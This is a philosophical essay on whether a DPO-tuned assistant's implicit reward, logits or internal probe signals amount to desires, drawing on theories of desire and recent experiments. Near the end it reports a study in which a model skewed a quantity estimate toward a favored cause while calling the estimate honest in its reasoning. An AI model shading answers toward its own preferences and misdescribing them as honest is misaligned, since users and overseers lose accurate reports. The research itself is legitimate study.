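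Here $s$ is the text so far and $a$ is the next token. $Q(s,a)$ is the token's soft value, which is the total reward, including the bonus, that the agent can expect if it writes this token and then continues as well as possible. $V(s)$ is the value of the text so far. If we use a model's logits as $Q$, the model's probabilities are exactly those of such an agent. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that each such value function corresponds to exactly one reward, and conclude from this that every language model is optimal for some reward.

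One might hope that the logits would reveal a reward that the probabilities conceal, since they contain slightly more information. But recovering the reward requires an assumption about what the agent is trading off. Rafailov and colleagues assume a KL penalty, and for a token that doesn't end the answer their equation gives:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s) - V(s')$$

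where $s'$ is the text with the new token added. With an entropy bonus alone, the middle term disappears. The same logits therefore yield one reward with a reference model and another without it, and nothing in the logits indicates which is correct.

The extra information in the logits doesn't help much either. Adding 3 to every logit at one position leaves the probabilities there unchanged. It raises $V$ at that position by 3, but this only moves reward from one token to the next, which inverse reinforcement learning can't rule out. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which trains language models by treating their logits as values, notes that this can make the value of a piece of text "arbitrarily inaccurate" at the start of training. A running copy does compute particular logits, so they are intrinsic to it, but an engineer could add a constant to them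 at each position without changing any of its answers.

### The endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, nevertheless read a reward from the logits of ordinary language models. They call it the endogenous reward and describe it as an "intrinsic and latent property" of any model trained to predict the next token. For each token, it is:

$$\hat{r}(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s')$$

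When we add up the rewards of all the tokens in an answer, each intermediate $V$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the value of the prompt is left:

$$\hat{r}(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

So the endogenous reward ranks complete answers to a prompt in the same order as their log-probabilities. In the poem example, it again ranks praise first. Li and colleagues themselves conclude that an answer that occurs often in the training data gets a higher probability and therefore a higher reward.

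They argue that this is a reward, and not just a relabeled probability, because two problems are mathematically equivalent. Training a model to predict the next token maximizes the probability of the training text. One form of inverse reinforcement learning, used to find the values that best explain a set of expert demonstrations, maximizes the same quantity. The logits therefore solve both problems. *LC-ERD* (2026) repeats the proof and recovers the reward in the same way.

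The equivalence is sound, but the experts in it are the people who wrote the training text. If they chose their words nearly optimally for some hidden reward, the logits estimate that reward. The model need not share it, just as a biographer can work out from a politician's letters what the politician wanted without wanting it too. Even this reading is doubtful for a DPO-tuned model, because DPO changes the logits for a purpose other than predicting text. Li and colleagues also accept that many rewards fit the same expert behavior, so their guarantee covers comparisons between two answers, not the reward itself.

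The endogenous reward works well as an evaluation tool. On RM-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 70.2% with it, about the same as the best conventional reward model in the comparison, at 70.1%. But the result depends strongly on instructions in the prompt. The model picked the preferred answer in 77% of academic pairs when told to judge by academic standards, but in only 30% of the same pairs when told to judge by the standards of entertainment. Changing the instruction therefore reversed its choice in at least 46% of the pairs. Both rankings come from the same weights, and both are intrinsic to a running copy. A defender who wants to call one of them the assistant's own preference has to choose a prompt, much as a defender of the implicit reward has to choose a reference model. The natural choice would be a system prompt that the developer has installed.

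Li and colleagues also used the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to train that same model further, which raised its average on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0% to 38.8%. Their theory drops the entropy bonus at this step, so the ideal result is a model that always gives its single most probable answer, though the actual training run kept a small KL penalty. In mathematics, the most probable answer is often right, which is why a model can improve by being trained to maximize its own log-probability. In the poem example, the same procedure would turn an assistant that praises half the time into one that always praises. Li and colleagues warn that the training could amplify a model's biases in this way.

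### Removing commonness without a second model

All these measures give common answers higher scores. Suppose the poem assistant has two ways of praising, "I love it" with a probability of 0.40 and "I adore it" with a probability of 0.10. By log-probability, "I love it" ranks first and "I adore it" ranks last, below criticism. The two answers mean the same thing, so it would be strange to conclude that the assistant most wants to give one and least wants to give the other.

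The implicit reward removes the effect of wording here. If reference A splits its praise in the same proportion, it gives the two wordings probabilities of 0.56 and 0.14, and both have an implicit reward of −0.34. But dividing by the reference makes the result depend on another model. This is the central dilemma for measures of this kind, because a raw probability depends only on the tuned model but mixes preference with how common an answer is.

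The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns of reward signals that become entangled with a policy's own generation probabilities. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, by contrast, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) explicitly define a reward as a measure of the difference between two policies.

The dilemma is less strict than it looks, because some corrections use only the tuned model. SimPO's division by length is one, though it corrects only for length. Another is to add up the probabilities of all answers with the same meaning, which gives praise its full 0.5 however many wordings share it. But someone has to decide which answers mean the same, and the sum doesn't correct for how common the message itself is. For example, an assistant might praise poems mainly because most of the comments on poems in its training data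 were kind.

A more general correction divides an answer's probability by its probability without the prompt. Liu and colleagues derived such a reward from Bayes' rule:

$$\pi_\theta(x \mid y) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{p(y)}$$

Here the constant of proportionality depends only on the prompt. The reward measures how strongly an answer indicates the prompt that led to it, so a stock phrase that suits any prompt scores low. Training mistral-7b on this reward gave it a score of 13.63 on AlpacaEval2, between the scores for raw probability and for DPO. Its answers were about half as long as those of the raw-probability model.

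Liu and colleagues took $p(y)$ from the frozen SFT model, but one could take it from the tuned model itself, run without the prompt. The result would be corrected for commonness and still intrinsic. However, the tuned model can supply many baselines. Suppose it gives praise, a mixed verdict and criticism these probabilities under three different conditions:

| Baseline condition | Baseline probabilities | Answer with the highest log-ratio |
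|---|---|---|
| No poem in the prompt | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | Mixed verdict |
| Told to be kind | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | Criticism |
| Told to be harsh | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | Praise |

Each of the three baselines ranks a different answer first, and all three depend only on the tuned model. A measure can therefore correct for how common an answer is and still be intrinsic to the model, but it needs a baseline, and the model's probabilities don't determine which one to use. The baseline with no poem in the prompt, which may seem the most neutral, gives a ratio that measures how far the poem has shifted the assistant's answers, so a reviewer who flatters every poet equally would have a ratio near one for praise despite being keen to flatter.

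Li and colleagues discuss another existing method, which shows a model an answer, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Because the model doesn't score the answer's wording directly, rare phrasing isn't automatically penalized. With the same Qwen model, this method scored 64.6% on RM-Bench overall but only 36.8% on code, well below chance. The method measures something closer to a belief than a desire. An assistant can judge an answer correct and still not tend to give it, and asking whether the answer is kind instead of correct could produce a different ranking.

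### Probes for feedback signals

The tuned model might still have internal states that indicate what it prefers, even where its answer probabilities do not. Researchers look for such states with probes, small classifiers trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. A probe for preference would not have to score wordings by their probability, and once trained, it would need only the tuned model.

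Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict the feedback a model received during tuning. They tuned each of four small models twice with DPO, once on data that favored helpful and harmless answers and once on data that favored toxic ones. They collected activations from the five layers that tuning had changed most and condensed them with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a small number of active features. All eight probes were at least 99.8% accurate at distinguishing texts that would have earned positive feedback from those that would have earned negative feedback.

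The probes may have detected only harmful language, which would explain the results more simply than a reward inside the model. Both kinds of training used harmless and harmful rewrites of the same dataset, and the researchers swapped the labels for the toxic models. A probe for harmful language would do equally well in both cases, by labelling harmless text "positive" in one and harmful text "positive" in the other, and the accuracies were almost the same. Marks and colleagues report no matching probes on the untuned models, which could have shown whether the information was there before tuning.

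A harder test used reinforcement learning to make three models write positive film reviews, with a reward based on people's ratings of individual words. The probes got the sign right for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones. But they ranked the words poorly, scoring between 0.02 and 0.09 on Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

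The researchers also switched off features that GPT-4 had identified as relevant to the task. The average reward of the models' completions fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and did not change in the third. So some of these features slightly affected what two of the models wrote. In a separate analysis, GPT-4 described 21 of 50 features in a tuned model as detecting opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 in the untuned model, so much of what the tuned model could recognize was probably already recognizable to the model before tuning.

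Their definition also limits what the probes could show. They define a "learned feedback pattern" as the activation differences that training caused and that improved performance on the training task. Such a difference is a comparative and historical fact, like the implicit reward. The activations themselves are present states, but something other than the definition has to identify which of them matter.

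Other work finds signals of quality in models that nobody tuned to produce them. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) reports that classifiers can extract reward signals from the internal representations of general models such as OLMo, Llama and Mistral. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) infers a reward for an RLHF-trained model from its outputs, but computes the reward with a linear layer on top of the base model's representations. If a base model's representations contain enough information to compute a reward, finding similar information in the tuned model is weak evidence that tuning gave it a preference.

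*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for neurons that predict value, meaning the chance that the model's reasoning so far will lead to a correct answer. The paper uses the same link between logits and values to motivate the search, but does not present it as proof. Such neurons would be present states of the model. But a person can predict that a rival team will win without wanting it to, and neurons that predict success would not by themselves show that the model wants to succeed.

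### What DPO changes inside a network

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, compared GPT-2 medium before and after DPO to trace a preference inside the network. They first trained a probe on the untuned model's last layer, and it could tell toxic comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy. They then looked for neurons that push the activations in the direction the probe had found. Each neuron has a key vector, which determines when it fires, and a value vector, which it adds to the activations when it does. They collected 128 value vectors that closely matched the probe's direction, and several of these made insults and swear words more likely.

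These vectors affected the model's output. Subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer while the untuned model generated text lowered its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, with only a small loss of fluency.

The researchers next trained the model with DPO on pairs of harmless and toxic continuations. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the weights, including the toxic value vectors, barely changed. Their cosine similarity before and after training was above 0.99 throughout. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the activations away from the regions where the toxic neurons fire. Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset. When the researchers multiplied the key vectors of just seven of these neurons by ten, the neurons fired again and toxicity rose to 0.458, as high as before DPO.

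The offset's effect can be described without the untuned model, although the offset itself is the tuned model's activations minus the untuned model's and so, like the implicit reward, depends on both models. On these prompts, the tuned model's activations stay outside the regions where its toxic neurons fire, and the tuned model's own weights determine those regions. Lee and colleagues needed the untuned model to discover this, but it is a property of the tuned model alone.

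This is the best example so far of a present state that could replace the implicit reward. It is intrinsic, it affects what the model writes, and it isn't simply the probability of a wording. It is less clear whether it amounts to a preference. The tuned model still has the means to write toxic text but seldom does, which resembles an aversion but also a blocked pathway. The details may also differ in other models. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) examined four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and found that a few toxic neurons are only part of the explanation.

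### What a probe would have to show

Training the same kind of probe on the model as it was before tuning would help to separate a signal of preference from a signal of content. Suppose a probe on the poem assistant distinguishes frank reviews from flattering ones 99% of the time. If a probe on reference A does equally well, the signal probably represents frankness, which a model can recognize without favoring it.

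Using the reference model for this test doesn't make the signal extrinsic, because the comparison is only evidence about the tuned model's present state. But taken literally, the test is too strict. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-2 represented toxicity before DPO and that tuning changed how often the representation became active. The test should therefore require only that the signal didn't favor some answers over others before tuning, since the signal itself may be old. An assistant that acquired a preference in an earlier stage of training would also fail the test. The test therefore suits claims about what DPO taught an assistant, but it can wrongly reject claims about what the assistant wants.

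The other test is to change the signal and see whether the assistant's choices change with it. If a signal represents frank criticism as the better answer, strengthening it should make the poem assistant criticize more often, including in wordings and languages the probe wasn't trained on. Weakening it should have the opposite effect, and neither change should damage unrelated answers.

Subtracting a toxic vector from the last layer doesn't quite meet this standard, because the vector directly raises the probability of particular insults. Removing it could be like taking certain words out of someone's vocabulary, which would make them more polite without changing how they feel. A convincing intervention would act earlier in the network, before the wording is determined, and change which message the assistant gives.

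Marks and colleagues did not run their probes on untuned models for comparison, and switching off the related features had small effects. The interventions of Lee and colleagues are much stronger, but they act on a signal that was already present and active before DPO. A signal that passed both tests, comparison with untuned models and intervention, would be intrinsic to a running copy, and it could disagree with both the log-probability and the implicit reward. For example, the poem assistant might represent criticism as the better answer and still praise half the time, because praise was so common in the text it learned from.

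## Whether theories of desire allow the implicit reward to be a desire

Premise 4 of the argument against is that an assistant's desires would have to be intrinsic states of it. Given the reworded premise 3, this means that an exact duplicate of the assistant could not lack one of the assistant's desires because of something outside the duplicate. Whether that is true depends on what a desire is, which philosophers dispute. Their theories also matter because, if the implicit reward does none of the things a theory requires of a desire, it is not a desire on that theory, whether or not desires have to be intrinsic.

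### Desires as dispositions to act

The most widely held theory ties desire to action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives a simple version, on which an organism desires something if it is disposed to act so as to bring it about. The disposition need not always lead to action, so Janet, in the entry's example, can want a mango and still be unwilling to go shopping for one. But the simple version implies that a woman who stutters wants to stutter. The philosopher Michael Smith defends a more careful version that avoids this implication, on which to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about.

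The simple version implies that the poem assistant has some desire to praise, because it praises half the time, but it also implies that the assistant wants to use commas. On the careful version, if the assistant praises poems because it wants poets to keep writing, it should switch to criticism for a poet who explains that praise makes her lazy. If it praises her anyway, the praise is more like the stutter. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look in language models for both parts of this theory, which are internal representations that could serve as beliefs, and dispositions to act. They argue that the models meet key conditions for having representations.

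Neither version involves the reference model. File A and file B, the two identical weight files with different training histories, would give the same answers in every situation. They therefore have the same dispositions and the same desires, yet criticism has the highest implicit reward for one and the lowest for the other. The implicit reward does show which dispositions training strengthened, as a defender might say, but a disposition that has been weakened can still exist, just as a smoker who has cut down from forty cigarettes a day to twenty is still disposed to smoke.

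Critics of dispositional theories object that the theories count some things as desires that are not. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, recounts Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who is disposed to turn on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from doing so, can give no reason for it, and doesn't seem to want the radios on. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* discusses a related worry about compulsions, which some philosophers exclude from the "genuine" desires that matter for a being's welfare. If Radioman lacks something that desire requires, an assistant may lack it too, but adding a reference model would not supply it. The encyclopedia's other candidates for the essence of desire include pleasure, the appearance that something is good, and attention that keeps returning to reasons for it, all of which are present conditions of whoever has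 the desire. A log-ratio between two models is not one of these conditions.

### Desires as states of a reward system

The reward theory looks more promising for the defender, because it defines desire through learning from rewards. Timothy Schroeder proposed the theory and developed it with Nomy Arpaly. In their formula, to have an intrinsic desire for something is to "constitute" it as a reward. (An "intrinsic desire" here is a desire for something for its own sake, which has nothing to do with intrinsic properties.) A reward, in their technical sense, is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning, which Pober describes in steps:

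1. The system predicts, from representations of its surroundings, how much reward is coming.
2. It computes how much reward it is actually receiving.
3. It compares the two and produces a learning signal, which is positive if the reward exceeds the prediction and negative if it falls short.
4. The signal updates the values that the system has stored, which makes the behavior that led to the reward more or less likely in future.

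Schroeder locates this system in the brain's dopamine circuits. In one example, Juan is learning to dance, and his partner smiles when he steps back at the right moment. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, Juan wanted the smile, or something it stands for, such as approval. People keep their desires while asleep, so Schroeder identifies a lasting desire with the way the system is organized, such that a representation of the desired thing, if one occurred, would help to produce a reward signal.

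In some respects, the theory makes it easier for a machine to count as having desires. According to the encyclopedia entry, a creature that can't move or feel could have desires, as long as it could represent things and learn from them in the right way. *Can Machines Have Desires?* (Tan, 2019) argues that the theory allows actor-critic systems to have desires if they can represent what they want. In these systems, which are common in reinforcement learning, one component chooses actions and another estimates how good they are.

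DPO training also contains something like the comparison in step 3. Each update on a preference pair has a weight, which equals one minus the probability that the implicit reward gave to the labeler's choice:

$$w = 1 - \sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose a labeler prefers criticism of the poem to praise. During training against reference A, the predicted chance of this choice rises from 50% to 74%, so the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.26. The implicit reward therefore serves as the prediction, and the labeler's choice is the closest thing to a reward received. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the side of the system that handles reward received, so on their theory the implicit reward is the wrong quantity to count as a desire, even during training.

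Pober's revision identifies desires with what the reward system predicts will be rewarding, because he thinks these predictions are what drive people to pursue things. In his example, Marge has never eaten frog legs and finds the thought disgusting, but she tries them at a dinner party to avoid upsetting her host, and loves them. On the original theory, she apparently wanted frog legs all along, because her reward system would have treated them as a reward whenever she got them. The revision also affects judgments about addiction. Addicts' reward systems overestimate how rewarding the drug will be. Arpaly and Schroeder treat this as a mistaken prediction and not a desire, but that distinction disappears if predictions are desires.

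This makes the implicit reward at least the right kind of quantity, but it doesn't make the prediction the assistant's own. If a developer put the finished weights into a new run with reference B, the predicted chance that a labeler would choose criticism over praise would fall from 74% to 23%. With a fresh copy of the assistant as the reference, it would be 50%, so the weights alone don't determine a prediction about which answer the labeler will choose.

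The deployed assistant differs from a sleeping person, whose desires persist although nothing is currently triggering them. A sleeper still has a complete reward system, but the assistant has lost the reference model, the labels and the program that turned them into updates. A developer could also attach the same weights to a different set of these components. Pober compares a lasting desire to a light bulb connected to a switch, and deployment would correspond to removing the wiring between them.

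If this is right, the reward theory may imply that an assistant with frozen weights has no desires. To have any, it would need some other learning mechanism that still works during a conversation, and internal signals that merely predict success would not be enough. Some people will doubt the theory for this reason, since it would be odd if a person whose brain stopped learning from rewards also immediately stopped wanting water. A review of Schroeder's book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a different doubt. On Schroeder's account, a hungry child who reaches for a roll wants it only as a means to keeping blood sugar and similar quantities steady, which the reviewer finds a stretch. These objections weaken the case for denying assistants desires on this theory, but they don't support counting the implicit reward as a desire, because they give no reason to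 look for desires in a comparison with an absent model.

### Desires as the best explanation of behavior

Interpretivists start from a system's behavior as a whole. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett proposes that we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. On his view, if such predictions succeed reliably and across many situations, the system really has beliefs and desires. David Lewis, in "Radical Interpretation" (1974), imagines knowing every physical fact about a person and asks which beliefs and desires would make the best sense of that person. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply this approach to language models. On the view they describe, a system has desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them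 explains its behavior well. Very simple creatures can therefore have desires, and consciousness isn't required.

One hypothesis about the poem assistant is that it wants answers with a high implicit reward and dislikes departing from the behavior of reference A. This hypothesis predicts the assistant's answers exactly, but a similar hypothesis would predict the answers of a network with random weights just as exactly, so the fit doesn't count in its favor. The implicit reward assigns a separate number to every possible answer to every prompt. Predicting the assistant's behavior from these numbers also requires the reference model's probabilities, so the explanation is about twice as long as a list of the assistant's own probabilities.

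A good interpretation explains behavior in many situations with few desires. If the assistant praises beginners' poems, overlooks small errors in their first programs and tells them that a collapsed loaf is normal, then "it wants to encourage beginners" explains all this and predicts what it would tell a beginner at chess, without referring to the reference model.

The interpretation based on reference B fits the assistant's answers as well as the one based on A, although the two rank the answers in opposite orders. Dennett accepts that two interpretations can sometimes be equally good, and that no deeper fact then settles which is correct. An interpretivist who judges these two interpretations equally good should conclude that neither ranking is *the* ranking of the assistant's desires.

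Interpretivism supports premise 4 less than dispositional theories do. How we make sense of someone's behavior can depend on their surroundings, so two duplicates in different surroundings might need different interpretations.

### Desires that depend on the world outside

Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure, XYZ. A person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth can be alike on the inside (ignoring the water in their bodies) and yet mean different things by "water". Tyler Burge extended the point to social surroundings. A man who believes he has arthritis in his thigh is mistaken, because arthritis affects only joints. If his community had used the word for a wider range of complaints, including his, the same man with the same sensations would have had a different, true belief.

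Desires seem to work the same way as beliefs. The person on Earth wants a glass of water, while the double wants a glass of XYZ. If so, premise 4 is false as stated, because a duplicate can lack a desire for water when the local rivers contain something else. This is the best objection to the argument against. If a planet's chemistry can help determine what a person wants, a defender can ask why a reference model can't help determine what an assistant wants.

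In Putnam's case, however, the surroundings change only what the desire is about. If the person on Earth would rather have water than wine, the double would rather have XYZ than wine, and both would walk equally far to get it. The reference model, by contrast, changes how strongly the assistant supposedly wants each answer, and so which it wants most. Files A and B produce the same English sentences for the same kinds of users, so "I love it" means the same thing from both. But that answer has the lowest reward of the three for file A and the highest for file B.

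Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, call the outside features in Putnam's and Burge's examples passive. These features lie at the far end of a long causal chain and make no difference to what the two people do now. Clark and Chalmers note a common complaint that such features play no part in producing action, and ask whether the mind, on this view, is even "in the present". The complaint may be tolerable when the outside features only determine what a desire is about. It is much more serious when they are supposed to determine the desire's strength, because stronger desires tend to win when desires conflict. If file A wanted to criticize more than to praise, and file B the reverse, while both made identical choices forever, a desire's strength would have nothing to do with whether it wins.

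Premise 4 can therefore give up its claim about what desires are about and keep a narrower one:

> How strongly a system wants things, and in what order, does not depend on anything that makes no difference to its present choices.

The argument against counting the implicit reward as a desire still works with this premise, because the reward's ranking of responses depends on the training reference, which makes no difference to present choices in an ordinary deployment. Historical theories of content don't clearly conflict with the new premise either, since they mainly explain what a state is about and explain little about why one desire is stronger than another.

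Lewis allowed for another kind of outside dependence in "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), where he argued that whether a state counts as pain can depend on what that state usually does in the creature's population. A madman can be in pain even though his pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers. The same might be true of desire, and the reference model could count as part of the assistant's population because the two are closely related. But Lewis uses the population to determine which kind of state someone is in, which gives no reason to subtract the reference model's log-probabilities from the assistant's to find out what the assistant wants.

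### When the outside thing is in use

Clark and Chalmers defend a different kind of externalism, which they call active. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that he believed the museum was there even before he looked, just as other people believe things they aren't currently thinking about. Twin Otto is the same from the skin inward, but his notebook has the wrong address, and this external difference makes him walk to 51st Street instead.

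The idea also applies to the order of someone's desires. A man with a failing memory might keep a ranked list of what matters to him and consult it before every decision. Swapping two items on the list would change how he spends his day. The list is at least arguably part of what makes him want one thing more than another, though it would not be if he never read it.

Clark and Chalmers require the connection to be reliable. Otto's notebook counts because it is there whenever he needs it, and losing it would reduce what he can do, much as losing part of his brain would. Contrastive decoding meets this condition if the program runs the reference model for every token. As the poem example showed, replacing reference A with B then changes the most likely answer, so the extended mind gives the defender a good case for that system. In an ordinary deployment, deleting the reference model changes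 no answer, so even a supporter of the extended mind has no reason to count it as part of the assistant.

Gertler argues against the extended mind, but she draws the same contrast between Otto's notebook, which plays an active role, and the outside features in the older examples, which appear to have no effect on behavior. If she is right to reject the extended mind, the reward belongs at most to a tool that the assistant uses. Neither side of the dispute would attribute a desire to an assistant because of a model it never consults.

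### Default policies in human choice

Some scientific models of human choice look remarkably like DPO. They start from the observation that thinking takes effort. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, propose that real decision-makers trade the usefulness of an action against the cost of working out what to do. If that cost were zero, the theory would reduce to the standard one, on which people simply maximize expected utility. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Changing Environments* (2013) measures the cost by how far deliberation moves a person from a prior policy $p_0$, which plays the part of a habit or default:

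$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[U(x)\big] - \frac{1}{k}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0), \qquad p_1(x) \propto p_0(x)\, e^{k\,U(x)}$$

Here $U$ is the utility of an action, $p_1$ is the best policy after deliberation, and $k$ sets how much the person can deliberate. The paper calls $k$ beta, but it works in the opposite direction from the beta in DPO. When $k$ is zero, the person follows the default. As in DPO, rearranging the formula gives a log-ratio plus a constant. The log-ratio here compares what someone does after deliberating with what they would have done by default.

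Suppose a woman orders coffee 90% of the time when she doesn't think about it. With ordinary thought, when $k$ is 1, she orders it 60% of the time. Her choices at other levels of deliberation then follow from the formula:

| Drink | Default | In a hurry ($k$ = 0.25) | Ordinary thought ($k$ = 1) | More thought ($k$ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Tea | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

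On an ordinary day she usually has coffee, but the utility of tea is higher by 1.79. We would naturally say that she prefers tea and drinks coffee out of habit. People's desires can differ from what they do most often, which answers one complaint about the implicit reward, that it can rank an answer first even though the assistant seldom gives it.

The defender can also argue that if a log-ratio can reveal a person's preferences behind a default, it seems unfair to deny an assistant the same treatment. The cases differ because the woman's default is part of her. It is the habit she falls back on when tired or rushed, and the table shows how it affects what she does. Payam Piray and Nathaniel Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, also place the default inside the decision-maker. They use the penalty for departing from it to explain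 why people find it hard to name the color of the ink when the letters spell the name of another color. Reading the word is the default, and it interferes because the person still has it.

Nothing in an ordinary assistant corresponds to this. If a user asks it to answer quickly, it doesn't revert to the probabilities of reference A. The closest a developer can come to changing $k$ is to change beta and train again, and the poem example showed that the result depends on which reference the developer loads. An observer can work out both the woman's habit and her preference by comparing her rushed choices with her leisurely ones, but an observer of the assistant has only one policy to look at.

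An assistant might have another kind of default. Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose such a model praises a poem 60% of the time when it answers at once and 35% of the time after reasoning. The log-ratio between these two policies would be intrinsic to a running copy, and it would resemble the human case more closely than the implicit reward does. It would still need support from other evidence, because reasoning might change an answer by correcting a mistake about the poem. It would also be a different quantity from the implicit reward, and there is no reason to expect the two to match.

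The human models are idealized. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) does not relate the KL cost to ordinary measures of effort, such as computing time and memory, but leaves that to future work. A default policy may therefore be a convenient summary of many habits rather than one thing the brain stores. That would weaken the human side of the analogy, but it would not make the reference model any more a part of the assistant.

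### Whether preferred outcomes make models write better

If a desire is a disposition to do what one believes will bring something about, researchers can look for desires in behavior. They can find out which outcomes a model prefers, give it a way to bring them about, and see whether it tries. Several groups did this in 2026. None of them used a reference model, so their results bear on whether assistants have desires that aren't defined against one.

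Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models write better when an outcome they prefer depends on how well they write. They first had seven models choose between many pairs of outcomes, which included saving people of different nationalities and religions, saving animals of different species, and adopting various policies. They then fitted a ranking of the outcomes to each model's choices. The rankings predicted 94% of the choices held back for checking.

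The same models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese, as if for a competition. They were told that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. In the main comparison, two prompts differed only in whether this outcome came from the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three other language models judged which text was better, without seeing the outcomes. Further comparisons tested whether the setup could detect any change in quality.

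| Prompt of interest | Compared with | How often its text won |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make the greatest effort | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

Highly ranked outcomes made no clear difference for any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas instructions to try harder improved the writing in 25 of them. Even the prospect of saving a thousand human lives produced no better writing than a prompt with nothing at stake. Larger gaps between the two outcomes in the ranking didn't help. The result was the same when models could reason before writing their essays.

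This result is strong because the controls showed that the models could write better, that the judges could tell when they did, and that the description of the outcome could affect quality, since describing harmful outcomes lowered it. On the careful version of the dispositional theory, the result counts against treating these rankings as desires, because writing well was an obvious means to the preferred outcome.

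That theory also requires the model to believe the promise. In the comments on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an online post about the study, a reader suggested that models can probably tell the scenario is fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes in the same prompts did change the writing, and that the models' written reasoning seldom showed suspicion. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since a model trained to avoid anything connected with bioweapons might write worse about them even in a story it doesn't believe. The effect of the harmful outcomes may also be evidence of aversions, which are a kind of desire. But the researchers chose those outcomes because training had probably taught models in general to avoid them, so the effect is weak evidence of any one model's own ranking.

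An earlier study from the UK AI Security Institute, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion using a different method. It measured five models' preferences among 72 possible donation recipients. When a user asked which of two recipients to support, the models' advice correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also more often refused to give advice when the choice involved recipients they preferred less.

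The researchers then told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two of the five models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient, by less than one percentage point. One leaned the other way, and two showed no clear effect. The researchers found no effect on longer agentic tasks, though these tests were too small to rule out a modest one. The advice is weak evidence of desire, because recommending a charity is almost the same task as ranking it. Slama and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may override a model's preferences, or that the preferences are learned associations rather than goals.

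### Evidence that preferences do affect behavior

Other experiments found that models shift their answers toward outcomes they favor. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause if it was below, or the reverse. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side of the threshold helped the good cause. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 considered 54 million, then revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, just under a threshold of 40 million. It repeatedly described the estimates as honest in its written reasoning.

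This looks much more like pursuing a goal than the essays did, because the model changed its method until it served the goal. It fits the careful dispositional theory well. But the researchers inferred the model's values partly from the biased estimates, so the same evidence can't also confirm that the values came before the estimates.

An exploratory experiment in the same paper avoids that circularity. The researchers told models to send bitcoin to a recipient using a tool that always failed, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. They separately asked the models how much they would like a donation to go to each recipient. Across recipients, the number of attempts rose with stated liking, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Persisting after failure is one of the ordinary signs of wanting something. But a model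 might also give up sooner because the recipient seems suspicious, although the researchers excluded cases where it refused altogether.

It isn't clear why liking affected persistence but not writing quality. Betley and colleagues tested the latest frontier models, but Zhou and Ackerman didn't because of the cost. The tasks also differ, since retrying a transfer is a single, obvious step, while improving an essay takes many small choices, none of them explicitly about the outcome.

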